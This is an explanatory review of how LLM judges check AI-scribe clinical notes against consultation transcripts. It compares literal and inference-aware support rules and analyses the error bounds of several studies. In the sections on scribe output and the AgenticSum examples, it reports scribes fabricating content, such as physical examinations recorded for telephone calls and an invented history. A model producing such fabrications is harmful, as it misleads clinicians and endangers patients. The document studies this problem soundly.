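# LLM judges and factual grounding: what happens when every claim must be explicitly stated in the source

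## How a judge model checks a clinical note against a conversation

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate text, most often text that another model wrote. Such judges often look for hallucinations, which are content that a model generated without any basis. The judge compares the generated text with a source and marks each statement that the source does not support. In clinical documentation, the source is usually the transcript of a consultation, and the text is a draft note about it. The results depend heavily on what counts as support. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, measured a mean hallucination rate of 35.2% on notes from 100 consultations under a strict rule, and 9.1% after they relaxed the rule and gave the judge medical reference material.

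### What an ambient scribe writes

Software known as an ambient AI scribe drafts such notes. With the patient's consent, a scribe records the visit in the background and turns the recording into a formatted draft for the clinician to review, edit and sign. Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, report that more than 4,800 clinicians at Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital system, have used one scribe across more than 3.5 million encounters. (Some of the team work for the scribe's vendor.)

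*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how a visit becomes a draft note. Microphones capture sound, speech-recognition software converts it into a transcript and guesses who was speaking, and a language model converts the transcript into a note. Each step uses only the previous step's output. If the software attributes a doctor's question to the patient, the note may present it as something the patient reported. Anything the doctor noticed or concluded but didn't say aloud is missing from the transcript.

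Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, users should review and approve a scribe's output before anyone acts on it, and organisations should keep auditing the notes for accuracy. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, places a scribe outside medical-device law if the maker intends it only to summarise the conversation, and inside if the maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatments. One note containing a diagnosis nobody mentioned does not by itself change a product's status, but the regulator expects manufacturers to design their products to guard against output that goes beyond the stated purpose.

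Many clinical notes follow the SOAP format (Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan), which the medical reference work StatPearls (2024) credits to Larry Weed. The Subjective section contains the patient's own account, including the complaint, its history, past illnesses, and usually medications and allergies. The Objective section contains what the clinician observed or measured, such as vital signs, examination findings and test results. For example, stomach pain that a patient reports is a symptom and belongs under Subjective, while tenderness that the doctor finds by pressing on the abdomen is a sign and belongs under Objective.

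In the Assessment section, the clinician uses the subjective and objective findings to reach a diagnosis. This section normally includes a differential diagnosis, which lists the conditions that could explain the symptoms and are still under consideration, and the reasoning behind it. The Plan section sets out further tests, treatment, referrals and advice, ideally including the next step if a test is positive and if it is negative.

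The Subjective section of a note reports what the patient said, and a transcript is good evidence of that. The Assessment and Plan sections record the clinician's reasoning and intentions, which a competent doctor may not state in full during the visit, because the patient may need to know only which pills to stop and when to come back. The format still has a place for the diagnosis and the contingency plan, so a scribe that fills it in may have to include content that isn't in the transcript.

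### The stomach-pain consultation

Vachhani and colleagues, who work at the vendor Augnito, print one consultation in full, and it includes most of the kinds of claim that judges and clinicians disagree about. A man has had burning pain in the middle of his upper stomach for about three weeks. It comes mostly after he eats, sometimes wakes him at night, and rises into his chest. Antacids help briefly. He has some nausea but no vomiting, swallows normally, has seen no blood or black stools, and has lost perhaps a couple of pounds because eating hurts. He has taken 400 mg of ibuprofen nearly every day for six months for a bad knee, not always with food. He drinks a glass of wine most evenings and quit smoking ten years ago. He takes Zestril for high blood pressure, and penicillin once gave him a rash. His father had stomach trouble, possibly ulcers.

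The doctor presses on his abdomen and describes the findings aloud: tenderness in the epigastric region (the upper middle of the abdomen), no guarding or rigidity, normal bowel sounds, no masses. The patient asks whether it is serious. The doctor says they need some tests and orders two blood panels and a breath test for *H. pylori*, explaining that it is a bacterium that can cause ulcers. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, starts a proton pump inhibitor (a drug that reduces stomach acid), gives advice about wine and meals, and asks the man to return in four weeks or sooner. The doctor never names a diagnosis.

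The generated note restates the history in medical terms, gives the man's age as 54, lists lisinopril among his medications, and opens the examination with "Alert, in no acute distress." Its Assessment lists peptic ulcer disease, possible *H. pylori* co-infection, gastroesophageal reflux disease (GERD) and hypertension. Its Plan includes the doctor's orders, as well as a non-penicillin regimen if the breath test is positive and a possible specialist referral and endoscopy if symptoms persist.

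### From claims to a percentage

Vachhani and colleagues score a note like this one by extracting the facts from the transcript and the claims from the note, then having the judge classify each claim as supported or hallucinated. A claim is one checkable assertion, so a single sentence usually yields several. The opening sentence of the stomach-pain note contains separate claims about the man's age, the length of the illness, the character and place of the pain, its timing, and how often it wakes him. The measured hallucination rate is the share of claims flagged as hallucinated, so a note with four flagged claims out of forty scores 10%.

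*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller worked example. It describes a system built at Stanford to check summaries of hospital stays against the patient's record. A hospital record is far longer than one conversation, so the system first breaks it into small facts and retrieves the most relevant ones for each claim. The judge then returns one of three verdicts (Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed) with a written reason. A generated summary for a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection yielded 30 claims, of which the judge found 27 supported, two not supported and one not addressed. It rejected the claim that doctors had intubated the man because of worsening septic shock, since the nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason. It found nothing about whether he had arrived vomiting. The summary's hallucination rate is 10% if both kinds of failure count,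 and just under 7% if only the Not Supported verdicts do.

The unit of counting matters at least as much. Chung and colleagues divided the same set of texts into 4,182 sentences and into 9,108 atomic claims. A sentence with five assertions, one of them false, is one failure out of one when counting sentences and one out of five when counting claims. Other audits count whole notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial scribes. That figure can't be compared directly with a rate per claim. If one claim in a hundred is wrong and errors are independent, about a third of forty-claim notes will contain an error.

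Some of what clinicians write is not a claim. Chung and colleagues found that 19.8% of sentences in doctor-written hospital summaries could not receive a verdict. Many were fragments or too vague, and others were instructions or expressions of doubt, which are neither true nor false. When a language model rewrote the text as simple statements, the share fell to 0.4%. That solves the practical problem, but rewriting a Plan involves choosing between meanings. "Consider gastroenterology referral" might become a statement that the doctor intends to consider one, or a statement that one would be appropriate if the symptoms persist. The transcript is the right evidence for the first statement, while the second needs to be checked against a medical guideline.

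The procedure starts from what the note contains, so it cannot detect what the note leaves out. A note that omits a penicillin allergy can still have a hallucination rate of zero. Even judges told to look for every kind of problem are poor at detecting omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes that differed by one planted error, checking whether the judge scored the flawed note lower. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

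People use machines for this work because human checking is slow. Three clinicians judged each of the 13,290 statements in the *VeriFact* dataset, which took 1,618 hours, or roughly two and a half minutes per judgement. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with an LLM judge on a different task, scoring summaries of patient records against a nine-part quality rubric. The clinicians took about ten minutes per summary, while the judge took 22 seconds and cost about five cents. At ten minutes each, reviewing notes from the 3.5 million Cleveland Clinic encounters would take more than 580,000 hours. Qualified reviewers are also hard to find, according to *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026).

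A judge can make two kinds of error. It raises a false flag when it marks a claim as hallucinated although qualified readers accept the claim as supported, for example by rejecting "for six months" because the patient said "for half a year". A missed fabrication is an unsupported claim that the judge passes. In *One note in three*, two of the three scribes recorded a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations, and during one of those calls the clinician had said that an examination was impossible. If a judge passed such an entry, a later reader would believe the examination had taken place.

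False flags raise the measured rate and missed fabrications lower it. If a note has N claims, of which qualified readers would reject U, and the judge raises F false flags and misses M fabrications, then

measured rate = (U + F − M) / N

A judge's missed errors and false flags can cancel out in its overall rate. Suppose readers would reject ten claims in a hundred, and a judge misses five of those but wrongly flags five others. The judge flags 10% of claims, the same share as the readers, but half of its flags are wrong. Assessing a judge therefore requires comparing its verdicts with the readers' claim by claim.

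### Faithfulness and factuality

The terms for these errors predate ambient scribes. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles and distinguished faithfulness from factuality. A summary is faithful if the source warrants everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true of the world, whether or not the source includes it.

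They also divided hallucinations by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the source; later writers, including Vachhani and colleagues, shorten this to contradicting the source. For example, an article about the London mayoral race mentioned Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate and Boris Johnson as the current mayor, but a model's summary described Khan as the "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source lacks. Another model's summary of the same article placed the election in 2016, which was factually correct but unfaithful to the source because the article never gave the date.

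A note can also be faithful to the conversation but wrong about the patient, and this is probably common in medicine. If the rash that the man with stomach pain had years ago wasn't caused by penicillin, a note that lists the allergy as he reported it is still faithful. A judge that has only the transcript also can't detect a word that the speech-recognition software transcribed incorrectly.

In 2020 Maynez and colleagues saw no consensus on whether a summary may include true material from outside its source. They favoured allowing it, since good human summarisers draw on background knowledge. Annotators found that 76.9% of the BBC journalists' summaries contained something the article did not support. There was less reason to allow such additions from the models of the time, because more than 90% of their extrinsic hallucinations were false. Those models are now several generations old,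 but the figure explains why a checker might flag every addition and sort out the true ones later.

Maynez and colleagues' definition of hallucination excludes paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document. Any fluent reader of English can judge what follows from a news story, but inferring a probable ulcer from burning pain after meals and six months of ibuprofen takes medical training. A definition that allows inference therefore has to specify whose inferences count.

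## What "explicitly stated" requires, and why people ask for it

An instruction to accept only what the source explicitly states is less precise than it sounds, because people use it to mean several different rules. The same claim can pass under one rule and fail under another.

### Four rules for support

Let S be the source, c a claim from the note, and K the background knowledge that the judge may use. From strictest to loosest, four possible rules are:

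- Restatement: S supports c if some sentence of S states c. This is the literal criterion.
- Entailment: S supports c if c is true in every possible situation in which S is true.
- Entailment with background knowledge: S supports c if c is true in every possible situation in which S and K are both true.
- Probability: S supports c if P(c | S, K) ≥ t, where t is a chosen threshold such as 0.9.

The man with stomach pain told his doctor that he had taken ibuprofen nearly every day for six months. Suppose the note records that he has taken an NSAID for more than three months. (NSAIDs, or nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, are the class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen.) This claim fails under the restatement rule because nobody mentioned NSAIDs or three months. It also fails under plain entailment because, although six months is more than three, someone could understand every word the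 man said without knowing that ibuprofen is an NSAID. Once K includes that fact, the claim follows with certainty, so it passes under both of the looser rules.

Small changes to the claim change the verdicts:

| Claim in the note | Restatement | Entailment | Entailment with K | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He has taken ibuprofen nearly every day for six months | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
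| He has taken ibuprofen for more than three months | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| He has taken an NSAID for more than three months | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Ibuprofen has irritated his stomach | Fail | Fail | Fail | Depends on t |

A claim that passes under one rule also passes under any looser rule, so a judge that applied both perfectly would never flag more claims under the looser one. The measured rate fell when Vachhani and colleagues relaxed their rule. The direction of that change was predictable, and it doesn't by itself show which rule is better.

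Adding a fact to K can only allow more claims under entailment with background knowledge, but under the probability rule it can also count against a claim. For example, high blood pressure is a good guess if a patient takes lisinopril, but a weaker one once K includes the fact that doctors also prescribe lisinopril for heart failure.

Even under the restatement rule, "explicitly" could require the same words or only the same meaning. If the words must match, the judge should reject "hypertension" when the patient said "high blood pressure", and a text search could replace the language model. Requiring only the same meaning forces someone to decide which equivalences are ordinary English and which depend on medical knowledge. A prompt that requires only that a claim be "explicitly supported" leaves that decision to the judge, which may not decide the same way every time.

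Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) give some evidence of such inconsistency in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. They tested an LLM judge on human-annotated news summaries. The annotators had labeled content "benign" if it was missing from the article but supported by general knowledge. When the judge had to call each summary consistent or inconsistent with its article, it called 50 of the 84 benign summaries consistent and 34 inconsistent, even though its prompt included annotated summaries of the same article. When "benign" was also an option, it chose that label for only 10 of the 84. The annotators often disagreed about this category too, so some of the inconsistency may come from the labels.

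### Two older definitions

Computer scientists needed a working definition of support long before they had LLM judges. In 2005 a European research network called PASCAL held a competition in which programs had to decide whether one short text followed from another. The organisers, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, wrote in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) that a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from it, given an ordinary understanding of language and common background knowledge.

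One of their texts mentioned a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis was that the cardinal died in 1993. In theory he could have been wounded in 1993 and died the next year, but the organisers still counted the hypothesis as entailed because their guidelines allow inferences that are very probable but not certain.

*A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) explains that linguists use the word more strictly, so that A entails B only if B is true under every interpretation that makes A true. Some critics objected to the competition's name for this reason, and Poliak would have preferred "inference". Under the guidelines for the second competition, which Poliak reprints, the test is whether a human reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". The guidelines also allow common knowledge, such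 as the fact that a company has a CEO. Textual entailment in the competition's sense is the probability rule with a high threshold, where K contains what most people know.

Even with ordinary news text, people applying this definition often disagreed. Two annotators gave the same verdict on roughly 80% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.6 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). PASCAL's organisers discarded the disputed pairs and about another 13% that looked controversial, removing about a third of the original examples in total. Three other teams later labelled all or part of what remained and agreed with the official answers 91% to 96% of the time. The definition works well on clear cases, but someone checking a clinical note has to judge the disputed claims too.

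In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a stricter definition for text that language models generate. A sentence s is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to P, s". Raters ignore whether the source is correct. They first work out what the sentence means in context. For example, they read "he was 25 years old" as a claim about George Harrison's age when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out.

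That claim passes against a source that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. No sentence states his age, but it can be calculated from the two dates. The claim that the New York subway opened in "late 1904" fails against a source that gives only the year. Attribution is therefore stricter than textual entailment but, because it allows deduction, looser than restatement.

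Rashkin and colleagues told their raters to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond what the text conveys, but the raters still disagreed on some items. One document said that "she" had received an award and elsewhere called her "veneman", while the claim named her as Ann Veneman. Three of five raters rejected the claim. Rashkin and colleagues accept that raters inevitably draw on their own knowledge of the world, and they let users of the framework decide how much inference to allow.

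Neither definition settles how to handle medical claims, which most people lack the background knowledge to judge. Rashkin and colleagues told raters to set aside any source they couldn't judge without expertise, such as a table of the enzymes in the Krebs cycle, and left those ratings out of the scores.

Their instructions also suggest asking whether the source would agree with the interpretation, a test from the ethics handbook of the American broadcaster NPR. A consultation has two sources, the patient and the doctor, and they might answer differently. The man with stomach pain may never have heard of peptic ulcer disease, while his doctor would know whether that was the working diagnosis.

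### A strict prompt and a repair loop

*AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) describes a system that summarises clinical documents, checks its drafts under the literal criterion, and rewrites what fails. The prompt tells the judge to count a statement as entailed only if it is "explicitly and unambiguously stated in the document", which differs from both the linguists' definition of entailment and PASCAL's. Anything that requires inference, clinical reasoning or prior medical knowledge counts as not entailed. The prompt also tells the judge not to use common sense, accept a statement because it is plausible, or guess what the author meant. The judge returns a label, an explanation that refers to the document, and a list of the problematic phrases.

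The system works in a loop:

1. It splits the document into sentences and scores each one using a language model's attention weights, which measure how heavily the model draws on each word as it processes the others. It keeps a fixed share of the sentences, those with the highest scores.
2. A language model drafts a summary from the sentences that remain.
3. The system gives each sentence of the draft two marks. The first is the strict judge's verdict, h, which is 1 if the source does not support the sentence and 0 if it does. The second is a grounding score, a, which is the share of the model's attention that went to the source while it wrote the sentence.
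4. The model rewrites every sentence for which h = 1 or a is below a set threshold.
5. The system marks the new version and repeats the rewriting if necessary. It stops when it has nothing left to flag, when a round produces no new flags, when the average grounding score barely changes, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

The loop can therefore end with flagged sentences still in the summary. The rewriting model also works from the shortened document, so it may not have the sentence it needs to correct a mistake.

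One of the printed examples shows both a benefit and a drawback of strictness. The source describes a patient whose headaches began 10 days ago. A scan found a mass inside the skull and what was probably an enlarged lymph node, and the pathology results were still pending. The draft summary described a 10-year-old male with metastatic disease and gave the pathology result as a benign tumour. The judge correctly flagged the age, the metastasis and the result. But it also flagged the patient's gender as unspecified, although the source calls the patient "he". Any English reader would infer "male" from that. The judge apparently treated "explicitly" as something close to "in the same words".

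In another example, a summary goes through the whole loop. The patient was a man with major depression and severe nausea. The first draft gave him a history of car accidents and a doctor named Stern, neither of which was in the source, and described his physical examination as normal. The corrected version drops the accidents and the doctor's name and reports the actual findings, including slow speech. These changes improved the summary, and its hallucination score fell from 4.2 to 1.8 (lower is better). However, neither version mentions that, according to the source, the nausea had led the man to think of suicide the night before, with a plan for carbon monoxide poisoning.

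Piya and Beheshti also asked 23 people to compare original and repaired summaries of three cases. Depending on the case, 78% to 91% of them identified the original as having more hallucinated content, which the survey defined as content that the source note does not support. Four of the participants had an MBBS or equivalent medical degree, and another four had a doctorate of some kind. The result is good evidence that the loop removes unsupported content, at least from the drafts of small and mid-sized models, but it doesn't show whether a clinician would have wanted to keep any of it.

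General-purpose tools tend to specify the rule less precisely. RAGAS, an open-source evaluation toolkit, includes a claim-by-claim check of a text against a reference. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to notes that a language model had drafted from nurses' speech at a hospital in Taiwan. The paper defined a hallucination as any content without support from the transcript, and reported a rate of 2.51%. "Support" could refer to any of the four rules, so the judge model had to interpret it. The rate is not comparable with the 35.2% from doctors' consultations, because the nurses were recording their own observations and actions, often with English medical terms, so the model drafting the notes probably had less to interpret.

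FACTS Grounding, a public benchmark, has judges assess a whole response at once instead of claim by claim. According to Tamber and colleagues, it combines the verdicts of three models from different companies so that no single judge can favour its own output. Tamber's team tested lightly adapted versions of the RAGAS and FACTS Grounding prompts on four sets of summaries with human labels. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, balanced accuracy was 73.0% for the RAGAS prompt and 76.6% for the FACTS Grounding prompt. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and the accuracy on hallucinated ones, and 50% is chance. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current judges may well do better.

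### The argument for the literal criterion

Piya and Beheshti want a strict rule because an unsupported diagnosis or treatment can misrepresent the patient's condition and mislead whoever makes the next decision. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The source is the only evidence the judge has.
2. An inference can be wrong without the reader noticing.
3. A judge that may infer will let fluent fabrications through.
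4. Therefore the judge should flag everything that the source does not state.

The premise is right about the facts of the case, which have to come from S. The judge has also learned a great deal of medicine, and developers can give it textbooks and guidelines, but all of this is knowledge about patients in general. A textbook can establish that NSAIDs cause ulcers, but not that this man has one or that his doctor suspected one. That doesn't mean the judge should ignore K when working out what S means. It couldn't do so anyway, since even reading "he" as male requires knowledge of English.

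Wrong inferences look just like right ones, so readers miss them. Rashkin and colleagues warned their raters that a fluent response can contain slight inaccuracies that are hard to see at first glance. Someone who read "metastatic involvement" in the headache patient's summary would have had no obvious reason to doubt it. The clinician who reviews a scribe's draft was in the room, but may be in a hurry and can easily skim past a false statement that fits the case. A colleague who opens the record a year later has no memory of the visit to compare it with.

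A stronger objection is that some inferences can't go wrong. If the man took ibuprofen for six months, he took an NSAID for six months. The danger of unnoticed errors is a reason to distrust merely probable claims, but not to flag claims that follow with certainty.

The argument is strongest for fluent fabrications. Piya and Beheshti point out that language models tend to fill gaps with whatever was typical in their training data, especially when the source is vague or incomplete, which makes these fabrications probable by construction. A judge that accepts whatever is probable given S and K will therefore accept many of the fabrications that the writing model is most likely to produce. If the two models learned from similar data, they will also tend to rate the same claims as plausible. For example, most patients who walk into a clinic are alert and not in acute distress, so a model can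 write that in almost any note and usually be right, whether or not the doctor made the observation. Piya and Beheshti exclude clinical knowledge for a related reason, to reduce confirmation bias in the judge.

Developers could allow some inferences and forbid others by choosing entailment with background knowledge, restricting K to definitions and drug classes, and forbidding guesses about what happened during the visit. In principle, this rule keeps the NSAID claim and still catches the invented observation. Whether a judge can apply it reliably needs testing. Tamber and colleagues' judge was erratic about true but unstated content, and PASCAL's annotators disagreed on a fifth of their news examples. But neither test used a detailed rule written for medical claims, so they are weak evidence that such a rule would fail. The literal criterion also requires judgement, as the objection to "male"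 shows.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that an unstated claim is a fabrication, m the cost of missing a fabrication, and f the cost of a false flag. Flagging the claim is worthwhile if

p × m > (1 − p) × f, or equivalently p > f / (f + m)

If missing a fabrication is 99 times as bad as flagging a true claim, the judge should flag any claim with more than a 1% chance of being fabricated. It would then flag most diagnoses nobody named and examinations nobody mentioned. It would not flag the NSAID claim, because the chance that it was fabricated is practically zero.

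When false flags are rare, defenders of strictness can plausibly argue that they do little harm, since a reviewer needs only a few seconds to dismiss one. But competent writers often include unstated material, as the BBC journalists' summaries showed. Rashkin and colleagues' raters studied another set of news summaries, based on journalists' own highlights, and found only 54% of the interpretable summaries fully attributable to the article. One summary mentioned that the football club Blackpool were bottom of their division, which the article hadn't said, perhaps because its writer expected sports readers to know. A reviewer who keeps dismissing flags like that will probably start to check all flags less carefully. False flags also do more harm when software acts on them directly. In a loop like AgenticSum's, the model may delete or weaken a correct statement before any clinician has seen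 it.

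## The experiment that changed the rule on 100 notes

Vachhani and colleagues wrote a detailed rule for medical claims and compared it with the literal one. Their April 2026 study used 100 anonymised consultation transcripts, with a generated SOAP note for each. A judge model checked the notes twice, first with a literal prompt (Stage 1) and then with a prompt that allows clinical inference (Stage 2). Human annotators also checked the notes. The transcripts and notes stayed the same, so the change in the score comes from the judging, not the scribe.

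### The two prompts

The Stage 1 prompt instructs the judge to flag anything the transcript does not directly state. The judge applied this instruction literally. For example, it rejected "nausea without emesis" because the word "emesis" was not in the transcript, although the patient had said he wasn't vomiting.

The literal judge also seems to have compared claims with a list of facts extracted from the transcript, because its stated reason for rejecting lisinopril is that the facts list "zestril". If the extraction step drops something the patient said, the judge may also falsely flag a claim that the transcript supports word for word.

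The Stage 2 prompt uses an inference-aware criterion, which also accepts paraphrases, equivalent terms and conclusions that a trained clinician would draw. It sets out a five-step protocol, so the judge reasons in writing before giving a verdict. It also has the judge search all four sections of the note for related information. The system retrieves entries for the judge from SNOMED CT (a standard vocabulary of clinical terms), ICD-10 (the World Health Organization's classification of diseases) and drug data that can link brand names to generic ones.

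Searching across sections lets the judge connect a penicillin allergy in the Subjective section with an antibiotic choice in the Plan. This is safe in the stomach-pain consultation because the patient did mention the allergy. But if a scribe invented an allergy and then planned around it, a judge that searched only the note would find the two claims consistent. The search is sound only if the judge first traces the supporting claim back to the transcript.

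The inference-aware judge must still flag a dose or test that nobody stated, and a diagnosis that a clinician could not infer from the conversation. The doctor in the stomach-pain consultation prescribed a proton pump inhibitor without naming a drug or an amount. If the note had included "omeprazole 20 mg daily", the judge should have flagged the dose, even though it is a common one. The Stage 2 prompt therefore combines two of the earlier rules for support, applying something like the probability rule to diagnoses and something close to restatement to doses and tests.

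### Five tiers of claim

Vachhani and colleagues sort claims into five tiers by their relation to the transcript, and divide the second tier in two. They illustrate the tiers with 15 claims from the stomach-pain case. The table below gives one example of each kind.

| Tier | Relation to the transcript | Example | Literal judge | Inference-aware judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct restatement | Penicillin allergy, with a rash | Supported | Supported |
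| 2a | Paraphrase or medical translation | "Postprandial" pain, for pain after eating | Flagged | Supported |
| 2b | Generic name for a brand name | Lisinopril, for Zestril | Flagged | Supported |
| 3 | Clinical inference | Gastroesophageal reflux disease | Flagged | Supported |
| 4 | Fabrication | Family history of colorectal cancer | Flagged | Flagged |
| 5 | Contradiction | Allergy to sulfonamides, when the patient named only penicillin | Flagged | Flagged |

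Claims in Tier 2 follow from the transcript, given the meanings of the medical terms. Claims in Tier 3 are only probable, to varying degrees. Tiers 4 and 5 roughly match the older categories of extrinsic and intrinsic hallucinations.

The hardest line to draw is between Tier 3 and Tier 4, because both contain things that nobody said. Vachhani and colleagues put the colorectal cancer claim in Tier 4 because it can't be inferred from any stated fact, whereas reflux disease can be inferred from heartburn at night. This test works for these two examples, but inferences vary in strength, so somebody has to decide how strong one must be to count as Tier 3.

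Vachhani and colleagues point out that both judges agree on Tiers 4 and 5, and conclude that allowing inference doesn't make a judge more likely to accept real fabrications. But if whoever assigned the tiers had already seen the verdicts, this agreement would be nearly circular, because a fabrication that the inference-aware judge accepted could easily have been put in Tier 3. A fair test needs someone to sort the claims without knowing what either judge decided.

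### What the judges and the annotators flagged

The literal judge flagged a mean of 35.2% of claims as hallucinated, the inference-aware judge flagged 9.1%, and the human annotators flagged 10.4%. In a sample of 100 notes, the 26.1-point difference between the two judges is too large to be due to chance, but the 1.3-point difference between the inference-aware judge and the annotators could be.

Vachhani and colleagues found three main patterns among the literal judge's false flags:

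- Diagnoses in the Assessment that the symptoms supported but the doctor hadn't named, such as reflux disease in a patient with heartburn and regurgitation.
- Medical terms for plain descriptions, such as "dyspnea on exertion" for a patient who gets breathless on the stairs.
- Plan entries that follow clinical guidelines, such as an HbA1c test (a measure of average blood sugar) for a patient with classic symptoms of diabetes.

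They report that the inference-aware judge correctly accepted the vast majority of these claims. The claims it still flagged were mostly invented medical history and unsupported medications.

The HbA1c example seems to conflict with the Stage 2 prompt, which appears to require a flag for any test that nobody stated. If the doctor never mentioned the test, either the judge did not follow its condition or the condition is less strict than it sounds.

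Vachhani and colleagues don't say how common each pattern was. If most of the 26.1 points came from medical terms, nearly everyone could accept the change, but we would learn little about diagnoses nobody named. If most came from diagnoses and plans, the result would depend on the claims clinicians are most likely to dispute. In the stomach-pain case, the inference-aware judge reversed ten of the literal judge's flags, five on equivalent terms and five on inferences. But these are chosen examples, so the even split may not hold across the 100 notes.

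### How many of the literal judge's flags were right

The published rates put limits on how accurate the literal judge can have been. They are mean rates, which are usually averages of the rates for individual notes, so a short note would count as much as a long one. If one note has 5 flags among 10 claims and another has 4 among 40, the mean rate is 30%, although the judge flagged only 18% of the claims overall. For simplicity, suppose that the published figures describe a single pool of 1,000 claims.

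The literal judge then flagged 352 claims, and the annotators rejected 104. Even if the judge caught all 104, its other 248 flags were false. If it missed some of the 104, it raised more than 248 false flags. In the notation used earlier, with F for false flags and M for missed fabrications,

F = 352 − 104 + M = 248 + M

The judge flagged 35.2% of claims, and at least 24.8 percentage points of that were false flags. At most 104 of the 352 flags, or 29.5%, were therefore right. On a typical note of forty claims, the judge would raise about 14 flags, at least ten of them false.

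The minimum of 24.8 points doesn't depend on pooling the claims, because the same subtraction works within each note and the results can be averaged. The 29.5% could be somewhat higher or lower, though, if long and short notes have different rates.

The number of flagged claims fell from 352 to 91, so the inference-aware judge must have accepted at least 261 claims that the literal judge had flagged. The annotators rejected at most 104 of those 261 claims. They therefore agreed with at least 157 of the changes, or 60%, which means that relaxing the rule corrected more verdicts than it made wrong.

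By the earlier test, flags that are right 29.5% of the time are still worth having, on average, if missing a fabrication is more than about 2.4 times as bad as raising a false flag. Many clinicians would probably put the ratio much higher for an invented allergy. So the literal judge might be useful for deciding what a clinician should double-check, but 35.2% is a bad estimate of how much of the notes the scribe made up.

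The bounds also assume that the annotators' verdicts are correct, but annotators miss things. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with clinicians sentence by sentence on 40 notes. The judge flagged 86% of the sentences that the clinicians had marked as hallucinated, but only 21% of its flags matched theirs. After an adjudicator reviewed every disagreement, the number of hallucinated sentences rose from 44 to 102, though the adjudicator could see the judge's verdicts and may have leaned towards them. If Vachhani and colleagues' annotators had also missed as many fabrications as they found, the true rate would be 20.8%, and up to 59% of the literal judge's flags could have been right.

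### Similar totals and different claims

Vachhani and colleagues treat the small difference between 9.1% and 10.4% as evidence that the inference-aware judge agrees with clinicians, and describe it as within the variation expected between annotators. But false flags and missed fabrications can cancel out in the totals.

Suppose again that there are 1,000 claims, of which the inference-aware judge flags 91 and the annotators reject 104. The number that both reject could be anything from 0 to 91:

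| Claims rejected by both | False flags | Missed fabrications | Share of the judge's flags that are right | Claims with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 0 | 13 | 100% | 98.7% |
| 46 | 45 | 58 | 51% | 89.7% |
| 9 | 82 | 95 | 10% | 82.3% |
| 0 | 91 | 104 | 0% | 80.5% |

The two published rates are the same in every row. The third row shows roughly what would happen if the judge picked 91 claims at random. It would still agree with the annotators on 82% of claims, because both accept most claims. High simple agreement would therefore be little evidence that the judge can find fabrications.

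No sensible judge would do as badly as those in the bottom two rows. The second row is more worrying because a judge could easily have caught the blatant inventions, missed the plausible ones and raised some false flags. It would then have missed more than half of what the annotators rejected, yet its overall rate would still look almost perfect.

A claim-by-claim comparison would settle this and wouldn't need to be large, but Vachhani and colleagues don't give one. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) uses a judge to check the reasoning that AI systems give for clinical answers. Two of the researchers labelled samples of the judge's material blind, including 150 claims to check for factual accuracy and 100 to check against the source.

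Vachhani and colleagues also don't report how many fabrications the judges missed. One way to measure this is to plant errors, as Fox and colleagues did when testing judge designs. Someone could add one invented but plausible detail to each of the 100 notes and count how often each judge flags it. Fox and colleagues argue that a detection rate can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate. The reverse is also true, because a judge can always reduce its false alarms by flagging less.

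### Several changes at once

Between the two stages, Vachhani and colleagues changed the rule, added the five-step protocol and the search across sections, and supplied reference material. They didn't run an ablation, a test that adds or removes one component at a time to measure its effect, so we can't tell how much of the 26.1-point fall came from the new rule.

Some of it may have come from more careful reading. A judge that has to reason before deciding might treat "no vomiting" and "without emesis" as equivalent, and accept the claim even under the literal criterion. The effect of the reference material is harder to guess. A current language model can almost certainly identify Zestril as lisinopril without looking it up, so the lookup may add little. It might matter more for rarer drugs and conditions.

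Testing each rule with and without the reference material, in four runs on the same notes, would separate the effects of the two main factors, the rule and the material. All four runs could use the same five steps and the same search. In their census of commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues isolated the effect of a review instruction by changing only its wording and keeping the model, the evidence and every setting fixed.

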